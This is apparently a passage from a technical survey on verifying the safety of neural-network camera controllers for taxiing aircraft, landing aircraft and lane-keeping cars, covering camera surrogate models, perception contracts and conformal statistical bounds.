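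They object to latent variables because the range of a latent variable has no physical meaning, so nobody can say how wide it should be. A wide range enlarges the set of possible images, and with it the set of possible control actions, so after a few steps the reachable set is too large to be useful. They show this for a pendulum whose angle and speed are known almost exactly. The deterministic model gives narrow bounds for each pixel, while the adversarial generator, with its two latent variables limited to values between −0.1 and 0.1, gives a blurred pendulum and noise all over the background.

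In their later work on action-guided splitting, Geng and colleagues compare a deterministic camera model with an adversarial generator on four test problems. The deterministic model's image error is 3.2 to 16.6 times lower, and the error in the resulting control action is 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. With the same verifier, the deterministic model gives reachable sets that are 2 to 637 times smaller.

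These problems suit a model without latent variables. In CartPole and similar tasks, the state completely determines the image, so a latent variable can only add variation that doesn't exist. Taxiing is not among the four problems. Two taxiing images from the same crosstrack position and heading can differ because the centerline is dashed and the aircraft may be level with a dash or a gap. A network that can produce only one image per state and is penalized for every wrong pixel will tend toward the average of the two, a faint continuous line that would not appear in a real camera image. Adding the distance along the runway to the state would help with the dashes, but not with light, rain or tyre marks. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

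Akinwande and colleagues' main argument for their stochastic world model is that a deterministic model is easier to verify because it leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. But they accept that latent variables without a meaning are a poor basis for a guarantee, since a range of noise values doesn't correspond to any range of conditions. They therefore keep the latent variables and tie each one to a physical quantity.

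In their model, the state alone determines the layout of the scene. The latent variables z then adjust its appearance. For each channel h of the last feature layer, and again for the finished image, the network computes

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z. This can make a feature stronger or weaker and the image brighter or darker, but it does not move anything. For the colour version of the braking system, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, between 0° and 90°. The simulator records it for every training image, so the network can learn by direct comparison with the right image, without a discriminator, in about 30 seconds. All other parts of the network are of types that verifiers handle well. For instance, it avoids a common form of normalisation that divides by a number computed from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

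It is easy to see what a proof with this model covers and what it leaves out. The proof holds for any height of the sun. It also covers sequences in which the sun jumps between frames, which is unnecessary but harmless, since the sequences in which the sun stays in place are covered too. The model has no latent variable for rain, so the proof covers rain only where it looks like a change in the sun's height.

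Geng and colleagues are right that unneeded latent variables make a proof fail unnecessarily, and Akinwande and colleagues are right that removing needed ones lets a proof succeed only because the model omits real conditions. The second mistake is worse, because users can see that a proof has failed but not that the model is missing a condition. Images of a runway or road taken from the same state clearly differ, so I expect any useful model of them to need some latent variables.

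*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) instead uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few latent variables and another reconstructs the image from them. The verifier can then work with the latent variables instead of all the pixels. Estornell and colleagues point out that the resulting sets may not contain all real observations, because a learned model generates the images. The same is true of the adversarial generator and both world models.

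### What the fidelity figures measure

Akinwande and colleagues compared several models on images they had not used to train their own networks. The table gives each model's root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its structural similarity. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images, and is 1 if the images are identical.

| Task | Camera model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
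|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional generator | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Stochastic world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | Adversarial generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | Stochastic world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Adversarial generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
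| Braking, colour | Stochastic world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models do better in every comparison, often with far fewer parameters. They outperform even the distilled taxiing generator, which had an unfair advantage because its training included the test images.

But the comparison favours the world models in another way. The adversarial generators drew a single image for each test image, with their latent variables fixed at the middle of the range, so a generator got no credit if other latent values would have matched the test image perfectly. The taxiing world models were scored the same way, and only the colour braking model received the true height of the sun. The taxiing figures therefore show how well each model draws one typical image per state. A safety proof depends on whether the whole set of images contains the real one. The recall metric of Katz and colleagues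 tries to measure this, but Akinwande and colleagues give no recall figures for their models.

The pixel error of 0.032 is also larger than the changes in the attack by Julian and colleagues, which were at most 0.028 per pixel. The model's errors need not be dangerous, because they were not chosen for their effect as the attack's changes were. Still, we can't infer much about closeness in steering from closeness in pixels at the level reached so far. Akinwande and colleagues also run a more relevant test, comparing the perception network's estimates on real and generated frames. However, they show only the median and the middle half of the results, which leaves out the dangerous frames.

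An average over test images also hides the most important failures, where a common cause produces many bad frames in a row. If 10 of the 1,002 taxiing test images showed the same unusual marking, a complete failure on those 10 would barely change the average, but an aircraft taxiing past the marking would get only bad frames for several seconds.

Nearly all of these images are also simulated. Katz and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues used the simulators X-Plane and CARLA, so even a perfect score would show only that a camera model can match a simulator. The photographs from a model car that Ma and colleagues used are a minor exception.

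Geng and colleagues (2025) compared whole runs instead of single images. From each of many starting states, they ran the system once with the simulator's images and once with the world model's, and recorded the largest difference between the two paths over 20 steps. They then calculated a limit that this difference should stay within on a new run with 95% probability, and enlarged the final reachable set by that amount. For MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, the enlargement reduced the share of successful starting cells that they could prove successful from 96% to 94%. For CartPole, where small differences grow quickly, the share fell from 85% to 13%. The limit is statistical, and it covers the difference from a simulator, not from a real system with an actual camera. Their later work omits this step and leaves open whether the results transfer to the real system.

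The same experiment may also contain false proofs. With the adversarial generator, every MountainCar cell received the same verdict. Geng and colleagues explain that the reachable sets had grown to cover the whole state space, so no cell could pass. But their table fits better with every cell having passed. It lists a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, and elsewhere in the paper a positive result must mean a proved cell, because enlarging the sets lowers the recall. The proofs would then be false for the third of the cells from which the car misses its goal when the controller receives the simulator's images.

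### What a limit on the steering gap would give

No published result bounds the difference between a camera surrogate and a real camera for every image. Working out how such a bound would be used is still worthwhile, because it shows which difference researchers should try to measure.

Suppose someone could show that for every state s, and for every image the camera can take there, some latent values z satisfy

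|φ(real image) − φ(g(s, z))| ≤ η

where φ is the steering angle that results from an image and g(s, z) is the surrogate's image. This is a weaker demand than Ma and colleagues' assumption about pixels, since the two images may differ in any way that does not affect the steering. By the same induction as in their argument, it would be enough to carry the taxiing proof over to the real aircraft, provided that the program widens the steering range of every cell by η on both sides and repeats the calculation.

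The drawback is a larger set. In the earlier example cell, the steering angle ranged from −3.8° to −2.5°. With η = 1°, the range widens to −4.8° to −1.5°, and the number of successor cells rises from 10 to 27.

The linear equation gives the effect on lateral deviation directly. The steering law turns each metre of position error into 0.74° of steering, so a steering gap of η degrees acts like a position error of η/0.74 metres. If ε_p and ε_θ limit the perception error on the surrogate's images, the real aircraft satisfies

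|p| ≤ K (ε_p + 0.595 ε_θ + η/0.74)

with K = 1.009 as before. Every degree of steering gap therefore adds about 1.4 m. With the earlier values of 0.5 m and 1°, the limit was 1.10 m. A gap of 1° raises it to 2.47 m, and to stay within 2 m the gap must not exceed 0.66°.

It's hard to see how anyone could prove a value for η, because a verifier needs a formula for both sides of the comparison and the real camera has none. The largest gap observed in measurements is only a lower bound on η. Deriving η from a bound on pixel error does not help much either. The attack on the taxiing network suggests that changes of 0.028 per pixel can cause a perception error of almost 10 m in some states, so a camera model with pixel errors of that size could in the worst case be off by 7° of steering.

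The control term in Geng and colleagues' training reduces the right quantity, but only on average over the training images and for one particular controller, so anyone who retrains the controller has to retrain the camera model too. Akinwande and colleagues deliberately fit their model to the images alone.

### A search for failures in the simulator itself

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, examine the taxiing system directly in X-Plane, without a camera surrogate, on the same runway that Katz and colleagues used. They call the steering network convolutional, but they refer to Katz and colleagues for its training, so it is probably the same network or a close variant.

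They first lay a grid over the crosstrack position, the heading error and the distance down the runway (100 to 250 m), with 101 values for each. This gives just over a million states. For each state, X-Plane renders the image, the network processes it, and the program stores the resulting steering command. The rest of the calculation uses only the stored commands.

The program then computes how close to the runway's edge the aircraft will get from each state. Let l(x) = 10 − |p| be the distance to the edge in state x, which is negative when the aircraft is off the runway. The value

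V(x, t) = the smallest l along the path from x between time t and the final time T

is negative if the aircraft leaves the runway at some point. At the final time, V is simply l. For earlier times, the program works backward, because the smallest distance on the whole path is either the distance now or the smallest distance on the rest of the path:

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

where x′ is the state a moment later. In the limit of very short time steps, this becomes a partial differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi, which existing software solves on a grid. The states with V ≤ 0 are those from which the aircraft leaves the runway.

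The method needs each image only once, since all paths through a region use the same stored commands. It took 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every state on the grid would have taken 67.5 days. The program estimates what happens between grid points, which are 0.22 m, 0.56° and 1.5 m apart, so the result is not a proof. But it is based on the simulator's actual images, including those that a generator might never produce.

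They repeated the calculation with perfect perception to separate the failures caused by the network from those that no controller of this kind could avoid. Most of the failures caused by the network were near the runway's edges, where an aircraft pointing away from the center sees little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor. These failures were also more common on the right of the centerline than on the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

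From certain states 110 m down the runway, the network mistakes a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steers the aircraft toward it and off the runway. To check the cause, Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to see. When they pasted the marking into the night images at different strengths, the position error was smaller for fainter markings. Random simulations needed 145 attempts on average to find this failure once.

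Darkness did not always help. From some states near the left edge, 190 m down the runway, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the network could no longer detect the real centerline.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the search to five runways, three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. A grid becomes too large with so many variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate V, which removes any remaining guarantee between the sampled states. The marking caused the same failure again. Clouds made little difference, which they attribute to the way the software shrinks the image before passing it to the steering network. They used the failures they found to train a monitor that switches to a fallback controller, and to retrain the steering network.

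These findings and the taxiing proof can both be correct, even though in the proof the aircraft stays on the runway from almost every start that points roughly along it. Katz and colleagues trained their image generator on images from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal searched between 100 and 250 m. If both groups measured from the same end, which seems likely but neither paper confirms, the two stretches do not overlap, and the generator's training images did not include the marking. The proof would then be valid for every image the generator can produce but would not apply to the images that made the aircraft leave the runway.

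Neither the recall metric nor a better structural similarity score could have revealed the problem, because both rely on images from the same stretch of runway as the training data. New images from the first 300 m of the runway would have helped. An attempted proof using a generator trained on them might have failed, which would have been the correct result.

### Marks that no surrogate draws

That marking was part of an ordinary runway. A sticker or painted mark that someone adds later is a harder case, because more driving on existing roads would not add it to the training data.

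A proof with a camera surrogate has the form "for every state s in the set and every allowed z, the image g(s, z) leads to a safe next state". Training makes the images from g resemble the recorded ones. In an adversarial generator, the discriminator will tend to reject any generated image with a sticker because the real images contain none. In a world model trained by direct comparison, every pixel of a sticker counts as an error. A sticker that appeared anyway would be an artifact, and Katz and colleagues narrowed the latent range to remove artifacts. An image with a sticker on the runway is therefore not among the images g(s, z), and the statement remains true whatever the network outputs for such an image.

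Adding stickers to the training images would not solve this. The generator could learn to draw a few particular stickers, but an attacker would pick a different one. For a fixed state, the taxiing generator has two latent variables, so its 128-pixel images form a surface with at most two dimensions. If a sticker covers six pixels and an attacker can choose the brightness of each separately, the possible images form a six-dimensional set, and the generator's surface can contain only a vanishingly small part of it. Letting the position and heading vary as well raises the generator's maximum to four dimensions, which is still fewer than six.

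A safety margin around the generated images does not cover stickers either, unless the margin is too large to be useful. Covering a mark that changes one pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 requires a margin of 0.5, and a proof that allows every pixel to change by that much has to cover almost any image.

Even a small mark can have such an effect in the taxiing system, because the software averages only the 16 brightest of the 256 camera pixels in each block. A white mark that covers one sixteenth of a block therefore sets the whole block's value before the final brightness adjustment.

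Geometric models can include a mark on the road if the designer knows about it. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model, the mark would be an extra line, and in Estornell and colleagues' model, it would be an extra part with its own mask. Both models need the mark's shape in advance, and the second also needs a picture of it. Sato and colleagues computed the pattern of their dirt-like road patch for its effect on one lane detector, so a designer who listed ordinary markings, stains and repairs would not have thought of it.

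## Perception contracts: working back from safety to the error that can be allowed

The steering law receives only the estimated crosstrack position and heading error, not the image. If we know the vehicle's true state, we can calculate where it will go after acting on any pair of estimates. This calculation doesn't need a camera model, and no camera model can reproduce every mark that someone might put on a road. Researchers can therefore start from the safety requirement, work out which estimates keep the vehicle safe in each state, and then test whether the real network's estimates are among them. A *perception contract* is a rule that lists the acceptable estimates for every state.

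### The two conditions

Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract accepts in state x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two conditions, conformance and correctness. If the safety requirement is to stay in an invariant set I, the conditions are:

- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in I and every environment e that the contract covers
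- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) ∈ I for every state x in I and every estimate z in M(x)

Here h is the camera and network combined, g is the steering law, and f gives the next state. Together the conditions imply safety. If the vehicle is in I, conformance puts the network's estimate in M(x), and correctness then puts the next state in I. By the same argument, the vehicle stays in I at every later step.

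Existing tools can often prove correctness, because it involves only a few numbers and the equations of motion, not images. Everything that is hard about cameras falls under conformance. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier but correctness harder.

Li and colleagues describe a related method that Păsăreanu's group developed and applied to the taxiing aircraft. It derives the weakest sufficient assumption about perception from the safety requirement and the rest of the system, without using the network. The contracts in this section also use samples of the network's actual estimates, so that the accepted set lies where the network's estimates tend to fall.

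### The allowed error in one band of the lane

The first contracts of this kind were for lane keeping. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues developed the method in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), and Hsieh, Li and colleagues published the final version in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). Their car, a small electric Polaris GEM e2, drives at 2.8 m/s in a simulated lane 4 m wide and steers ten times a second.

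The constants they give are enough to calculate a contract by hand. Let p be the crosstrack position of the middle of the front axle and θ the heading error, with perception errors e_p and e_θ. The steering law, known as the Stanley controller, subtracts the estimated heading and adds a correction for the estimated position. The front wheels then point in the direction

φ = −e_θ − arctan(0.161 (p + e_p))

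relative to the lane, where 0.161 is the controller's gain of 0.45 divided by the speed. The true heading has cancelled out. In each step of 0.1 s, the front axle moves 0.28 m in this direction, so it moves 0.28 sin φ metres sideways.

Suppose the car is on the positive side of the lane. It makes progress toward the center if φ is negative, which means

e_θ > −arctan(0.161 (p + e_p))

The only errors that can break this condition are those that place the car closer to the center than it is, or turned further toward the center than it is. In the band from 0.9 to 1.2 m, the condition is hardest to meet at the inner edge. With a correct position, the heading error there must stay below arctan(0.161 × 0.9) = 8.2°. If the position estimate is also 0.2 m too close to the center, the limit falls to 6.4°. The same calculation for the other bands gives these limits:

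| Distance from center | Position error, heading correct | Heading error, position correct | Heading error, position 0.2 m off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.2 m | 0.9 m | 8.2° | 6.4° |
| 0.6 to 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 5.5° | 3.7° |
| 0.3 to 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 2.8° | 0.9° |
| 0 to 0.3 m | none | none | none |

The limits on perception error are strictest at the center, where the car is safest, because a car there can't get any closer and every error moves it away.

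The contract must also keep the car within 1.2 m of the center and its heading within 15°, because Hsieh and colleagues tested the network only in that range. Each step turns the car part of the way toward the direction of its front wheels, so the heading stays within 15° if φ does. At 1.2 m, a correct estimate already turns the wheels 10.9° inward, which leaves 4.1° for errors that steer the car inward too sharply. If the position estimate is correct, the contract can therefore allow heading errors in this band of up to 8.2° in one direction but only 4.1° in the other.

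Suppose we weaken the requirement so that the car only has to stay within 1.2 m of the center. With the wheels at 15° to the lane, the axle moves 7 cm sideways per step, which is safe in the middle of the lane. The contract can then allow a position error of up to 1.67 m at the center, where the progress requirement allowed none.

### How often LaneNet met the contract

The real perception system in Hsieh and colleagues' study is much larger than the taxiing network. It uses LaneNet, an open-source lane detector that receives colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. LaneNet finds the pixels that belong to lane markings and groups them by line. Other software then fits a curve to each line, transforms the curves into a view from above, and uses them to calculate the heading and the distance from the lane center.

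Hsieh and colleagues divided the tested range into 40, 80 or 160 cells and built the contract for each cell. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's average estimate from the true values. This formula accounts for predictable bias and gives the center of the accepted set. They then used the optimization program Gurobi to search the whole cell for the unsafe estimate closest to that center. The accepted set is a circle whose radius is slightly smaller than the distance from the center to that estimate. The contract for the finest grid took less than 23 minutes to compute.

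They then inserted the contract into the car's steering code, written in C, and checked the result with CBMC, a program that proves properties of C code. This covers differences between the formulas and the software, such as the code's use of a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

The safety requirement was that the combined error √(p² + θ²), with p in metres and θ in radians, must never increase. This leaves a gap because the combined error can shrink while the car leaves the tested range. For example, if a car goes from a lateral deviation of 1.2 m with no heading error to a deviation of 0.9 m with a heading 20° inward, the combined error falls from 1.20 to 0.97, but no cell covers a heading of 20°. A complete proof would also need a limit on the heading, like the one in the example above.

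To measure conformance, they collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The results varied greatly across the lane:

- In the finest grid, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates met the contract in several cells.
- Around the lane center, almost none did, for the reason given above. In some of these cells, LaneNet's average estimate was itself unacceptable, so the accepted set was empty.
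- The share was also low where the car was far to one side and pointed further outward. Hsieh and colleagues consider these states truly unsafe.
- Finer grids raised the share, and so did testing only on two-lane roads, where the estimates varied less.

Under a weaker requirement, that the combined error stay below 1.27, the gap at the lane center disappeared but the unsafe corners remained. A robot that drives between rows of corn showed much the same pattern, though its network and equations of motion were different.

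Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions, headings and conditions evenly, but a real car encounters some more often than others, so these percentages are not probabilities of a safe drive.

### Contracts that fit the safe estimates more closely

A circular error bound rules out many errors that would be safe. If the network is unbiased and the only requirement is progress toward the center, the nearest unsafe estimate in the band from 0.9 to 1.2 m differs from the true values by about 0.14, almost entirely in heading. A circle of this radius allows heading errors of up to 0.14 radians, or 8°, but it also limits the position error to 0.14 m, although an error of 0.9 m would be harmless.

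*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the circles with decision trees, which can describe less regular shapes. Two programs build each tree. A learner proposes a tree that accepts all the safe estimates in the data and rejects the unsafe ones. A checker, again Gurobi, searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would violate the safety requirement. If the checker finds one, the learner adds it to the data as an unsafe example and proposes a new tree.

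The experiment used 24,144 simulated images, divided into 40 regions of position and heading. In 30 of these regions, every estimate in the data was safe under a requirement that let the combined error grow as long as it stayed below 1. For a car at constant speed, the table compares trees that use only the position and heading errors with circles from the earlier method.

| | Circles | Decision trees |
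|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Safe estimates accepted, average of safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Safe estimates accepted, worst safe region | 64.2% | 100% |
| Safe estimates accepted, average of other regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Computing time per region | 5 s | 94 s |

Trees that also used the true position and heading found a contract in all 40 regions even when the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s.

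One contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the center and points 6° to 9° toward it. Its main branch accepts an estimate if the estimated heading is less than 0.132 radians (7.6°) further inward than the true heading, and if the position error in metres plus the heading error in radians, both measured toward the center, is less than 0.163. It sets no limit on errors in the other direction, because steering too sharply toward the center does not violate the requirement in this region. The contract has a similar form to the hand-made one above, but its numbers are less regular. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts themselves.

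A test on new images used 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the safe regions, the contracts with true position and heading correctly classified 99.9% of the estimates as safe or unsafe, compared with 88.6% elsewhere. If the contracts are sound, every mistake is a safe estimate that they rejected.

A contract can also reveal a perception error that happens to do no harm. In one simulated image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing toward it. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the software misidentifies the lane and keeps the car on course instead of steering right. At low speed, the car still meets the safety requirement, and someone watching only the car would notice nothing wrong. But the estimate violates the contract, which also covers higher speeds at which the same estimate would be unsafe. Checking estimates against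 the contract works only where other sensors measure the car's true position.

### Finding the conditions in which a landing is safe

Both lane-keeping studies fixed the range of weather and light in advance. If the network performs poorly in one of these conditions, its estimates spread so widely that there may be no contract that satisfies both requirements. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to remove such conditions. They applied it to a landing aircraft, whose path must stay within a sequence of shrinking three-dimensional boxes, so the result covers height as well as lateral deviation.

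The aircraft approaches from 2.3 km away on a slope of 3°. A network finds known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The algorithm varies the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun, and it works as follows:

1. It samples states and conditions and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 90%.
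2. It computes the reachable set under this contract.
3. If the set stays inside the boxes, the algorithm stops and returns the contract together with the conditions it covers.
4. If the set lies entirely outside a box at some time, the algorithm returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If the set lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes the conditions with the largest perception errors, and starts again with a new contract.

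After twelve rounds and 40,000 samples, it found a set of conditions in which the computed landing is safe. As expected, it had removed most of the very dark and very bright conditions, but also a region with almost normal brightness and the sun at 14° to 23° to the runway. In these images, glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the points it needs. At lower brightness, the same sun helped because it lit an otherwise dark scene.

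Li and colleagues checked the result with simulated flights. All 30 flights under the remaining conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions did not. When they widened the range of starting altitudes from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 flights from those states failed.

The contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. The safety proof does not cover what happens after an estimate falls outside the contract, and one of the 30 successful flights left the computed reachable set. In the second test, a drone flew through a series of gates in fog and poor light, and the contract contained only 72.4% of the estimates. All 20 flights in the accepted conditions succeeded and 19 of the 20 in other conditions failed, so the algorithm separated good conditions from bad ones well. But because more than a quarter of the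 estimates violated the contract, the flights are much better evidence of safety than the proof is.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from staying in a safe set to stability. Its contracts guarantee that a measure of the distance from the desired motion keeps falling, and the paper uses them to find the conditions in which the automated landing is stable.

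### Using a contract to correct the estimate

During a drive, the vehicle doesn't know its true state, so it cannot look up which estimates the contract accepts. It can use the contract in reverse. For an estimate z, the *preimage* is the set of all states in which the contract would accept z:

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ M(x)}

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state must be in this set. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learned such sets for the vision system of a quadcopter in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the idea to a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car in front. The correction picks the riskiest state in the preimage, and the controller acts as if that were the true state.

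In practice, the preimage comes from a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of possible states for each estimate. Its data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. The test in CARLA combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73%) safe and increased the driving time by 2.8% on average.

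In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also mattered. On the same roads and in the same weather, one of the three accounted for nine of the failures and another for none.

The method's safety theorem assumes that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe, which is doubtful for steering. The assumption makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough for an obstacle 10 m away is also enough for one at 15 m. But a sharp right turn that saves a car at the left lane line would push a car near the right line out of its lane. If the network's estimate is so uncertain that the preimage includes both sides of the lane, no choice of riskiest state gives a command that is safe on both.

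### What a certified defense would have to prove

Nautilus magazine reports that Sayan Mitra, a co-author of all these papers, and his colleagues have proved the safety of lane tracking for cars. Their proofs show that the car is safe if the network meets the contract. Whether the network meets it has to be tested, and Hsieh and colleagues consider a formal proof that it does well beyond available techniques.

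Even the proven half has gaps. Gurobi sometimes returns false counterexamples because of rounding and its approximations of trigonometric functions. If it finds only false ones, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they have not proved it safe.

The untested images are a much more serious problem. Conformance at 99.9% means 99.9% of the sampled images gave acceptable estimates, and the samples contained only ordinary roads. A printed road patch like the one by Sato and colleagues could produce estimates outside the contract in every frame without changing this figure. In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues argued that analysing the whole system has an advantage over verifying the network alone, because a vehicle can tolerate occasional misclassifications. Their argument is reasonable for random errors, but not for a patch that stays in view while the car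 leaves its lane.

A contract nevertheless defines how much error is too much, which work on adversarial attacks otherwise lacks. Astorga and colleagues suggest that attack programs could search for images that violate a contract, and that network verifiers could prove that a network satisfies it. For a defense against patches, the verifier would need to prove that the estimate stays in M(x) for every patch the attacker could use on an image from state x.

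The lane-keeping example shows what such a proof would be worth. Suppose a defense guarantees, at every position and heading in the tested range, that the position estimate is within 0.2 m and the heading estimate within 2° of the true values. The front wheels then point toward the center whenever the car is further out than

0.2 + tan(2°)/0.161 = 0.42 m

A car that starts within 0.42 m of the center therefore stays within that distance, and a car further out keeps moving inward. At 1.2 m, the wheels point at most 14.7° inward, so the heading also stays within the tested 15°. The limit has the same form as the earlier one for the taxiing aircraft, except that a degree of heading error now counts as 0.11 m instead of 0.6 m.

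To use this result, the designer of the defense has to bound the error relative to the car's true state. A robustness certificate usually bounds only how far a patch can move the estimate from its value on the clean image, so the network's ordinary error has to be subtracted from the allowed error. If LaneNet is already wrong by up to 0.1 m and 1° without an attack, the patch may add only another 0.1 m and 1°.

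## Statistical bounds and their cost over many frames

Even if 99.9% of the sampled images give acceptable estimates, an operator can't tell how likely a whole drive is to stay safe. Researchers use two methods to derive this probability from measured errors. *Conformal prediction* turns the errors into a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability, and a reachability tool then uses that limit as if it always held. *Probabilistic model checking* replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often they misread each position, and computes the chance that the vehicle leaves its path. Both methods have to account for the number of frames in a drive, because a small chance of error in each frame can make at least one error nearly certain over the whole drive.

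### A limit from measured errors

Suppose engineers have measured N perception errors in conditions like those of the planned operation. They want a limit q that the next error will exceed with a probability of at most α. Conformal prediction sorts the errors by size and sets

q = the k-th smallest error, with k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 39 measured errors and α = 5%, k is 0.95 × 40 = 38, so q is the second-largest error. If a new error is ranked with these 39 from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places. It exceeds q only if it ranks 39th or 40th, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%.

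The formula works for errors of any distribution, but the new error must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that every order of the 40 errors is equally likely. If k is larger than N, there is no finite limit, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. A limit that holds 95% of the time therefore needs at least 19 errors, and one that fails once in a million times needs at least 999,999.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. The true figure for any one set may be higher or lower, typically by about 3 percentage points for a set of 39 errors and about half a point for a set of 1,500.

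### What 95% per frame is worth after 200 frames

Two hundred frames cover a kilometre of taxiing at one frame per second, but ten seconds of driving at 20 frames per second. For lane-keeping drives of ten seconds, Sun and colleagues used an error model with 95% confidence for each state.

The *union bound* caps the probability of at least one failure at the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For 200 frames with a 5% chance of failure each, the sum is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To hold the total to 5%, each frame may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so each frame needs a limit that holds 99.975% of the time. The formula needs at least 3,999 calibration errors to produce such a limit, and with exactly 3,999 it returns the largest.

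Assuming that the frames are independent barely helps. The chance that all 200 errors stay within a 95% limit is then 0.95²⁰⁰, about 1 in 28,500, and keeping the total failure probability to 5% still requires each error to stay within its limit with probability 99.974%. At the other extreme, if the errors in each run were either all within the limit or all outside it, 95% of runs would have no bad frames. Both cases have the same per-frame probability and the same average of ten bad frames per run.

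Bad frames can be more dangerous when they cluster in a few runs than when they occur independently, even though fewer runs are affected. Independent errors put some bad frames in almost every run, but they are scattered and the steering corrects for each of them. If the bad frames cluster, only one run in 20 is affected, but in that run the aircraft settles off-center and stays there.

### One score for a whole run

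A better method scores each run by its largest error. For the taxiing aircraft, this is the largest value of the combined error e_p + 0.595 e_θ. Suppose engineers simulate 99 runs. With α = 5%, k is 95, so they take the fifth-largest score. If this is 1.2 m, the combined error stays within 1.2 m throughout a new run with 95% probability. By the worst-case formula for the linear loop, an aircraft that starts on the centerline and parallel to it then stays within 1.009 × 1.2 = 1.21 m of the centerline.

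The number of frames no longer appears in the calculation, and the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Longer runs still tend to give larger bounds because their largest errors tend to be larger, but this increase is measured from the runs instead of derived from a worst case over all possible dependences.

In this method, each drive gives a single score, even if it contains a thousand frames. The calibration runs must be as long as the run to be covered, start from the same range of states and record the vehicle's true position. They must also use the same controller, because its steering affects which images the camera records. Using the same controller has the advantage that the runs include the states that perception errors steer the vehicle into.

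*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes both a union bound over time steps and a limit for the whole run. It combines the whole-run limit with a sampled guarantee about starting states, as in the lane-following work of Ma and colleagues.

Engineers could also score each run by its largest lateral deviation and skip the perception error. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) similarly scores each run by how far it strays outside a series of sets that lead safely to the goal.

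*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled 381 whole runs of the taxiing aircraft in a simulator, which took two hours. The aircraft started 5 m from the centerline, pointing 10° to the side, and random noise disturbed every pixel of the reduced image. It had to be within 1 m of the centerline after 100 m, with a probability of 90%. With 381 runs, the share of sampled runs within any given distance of the centerline differs from the true probability by at most 0.1, with 99.9% confidence.

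The aircraft did not meet the requirement. Among the sampled runs, 90% ended within 1.9 m, but with a tolerance of 0.1 this guarantees only an 80% probability of ending within that distance. A second calculation, which needs 126 runs and uses the largest deviation among them, gives a bound of 2.25 m with 90% probability. Both bounds apply only to the position at the end of the 100 m.

### Smaller limits where the network is accurate

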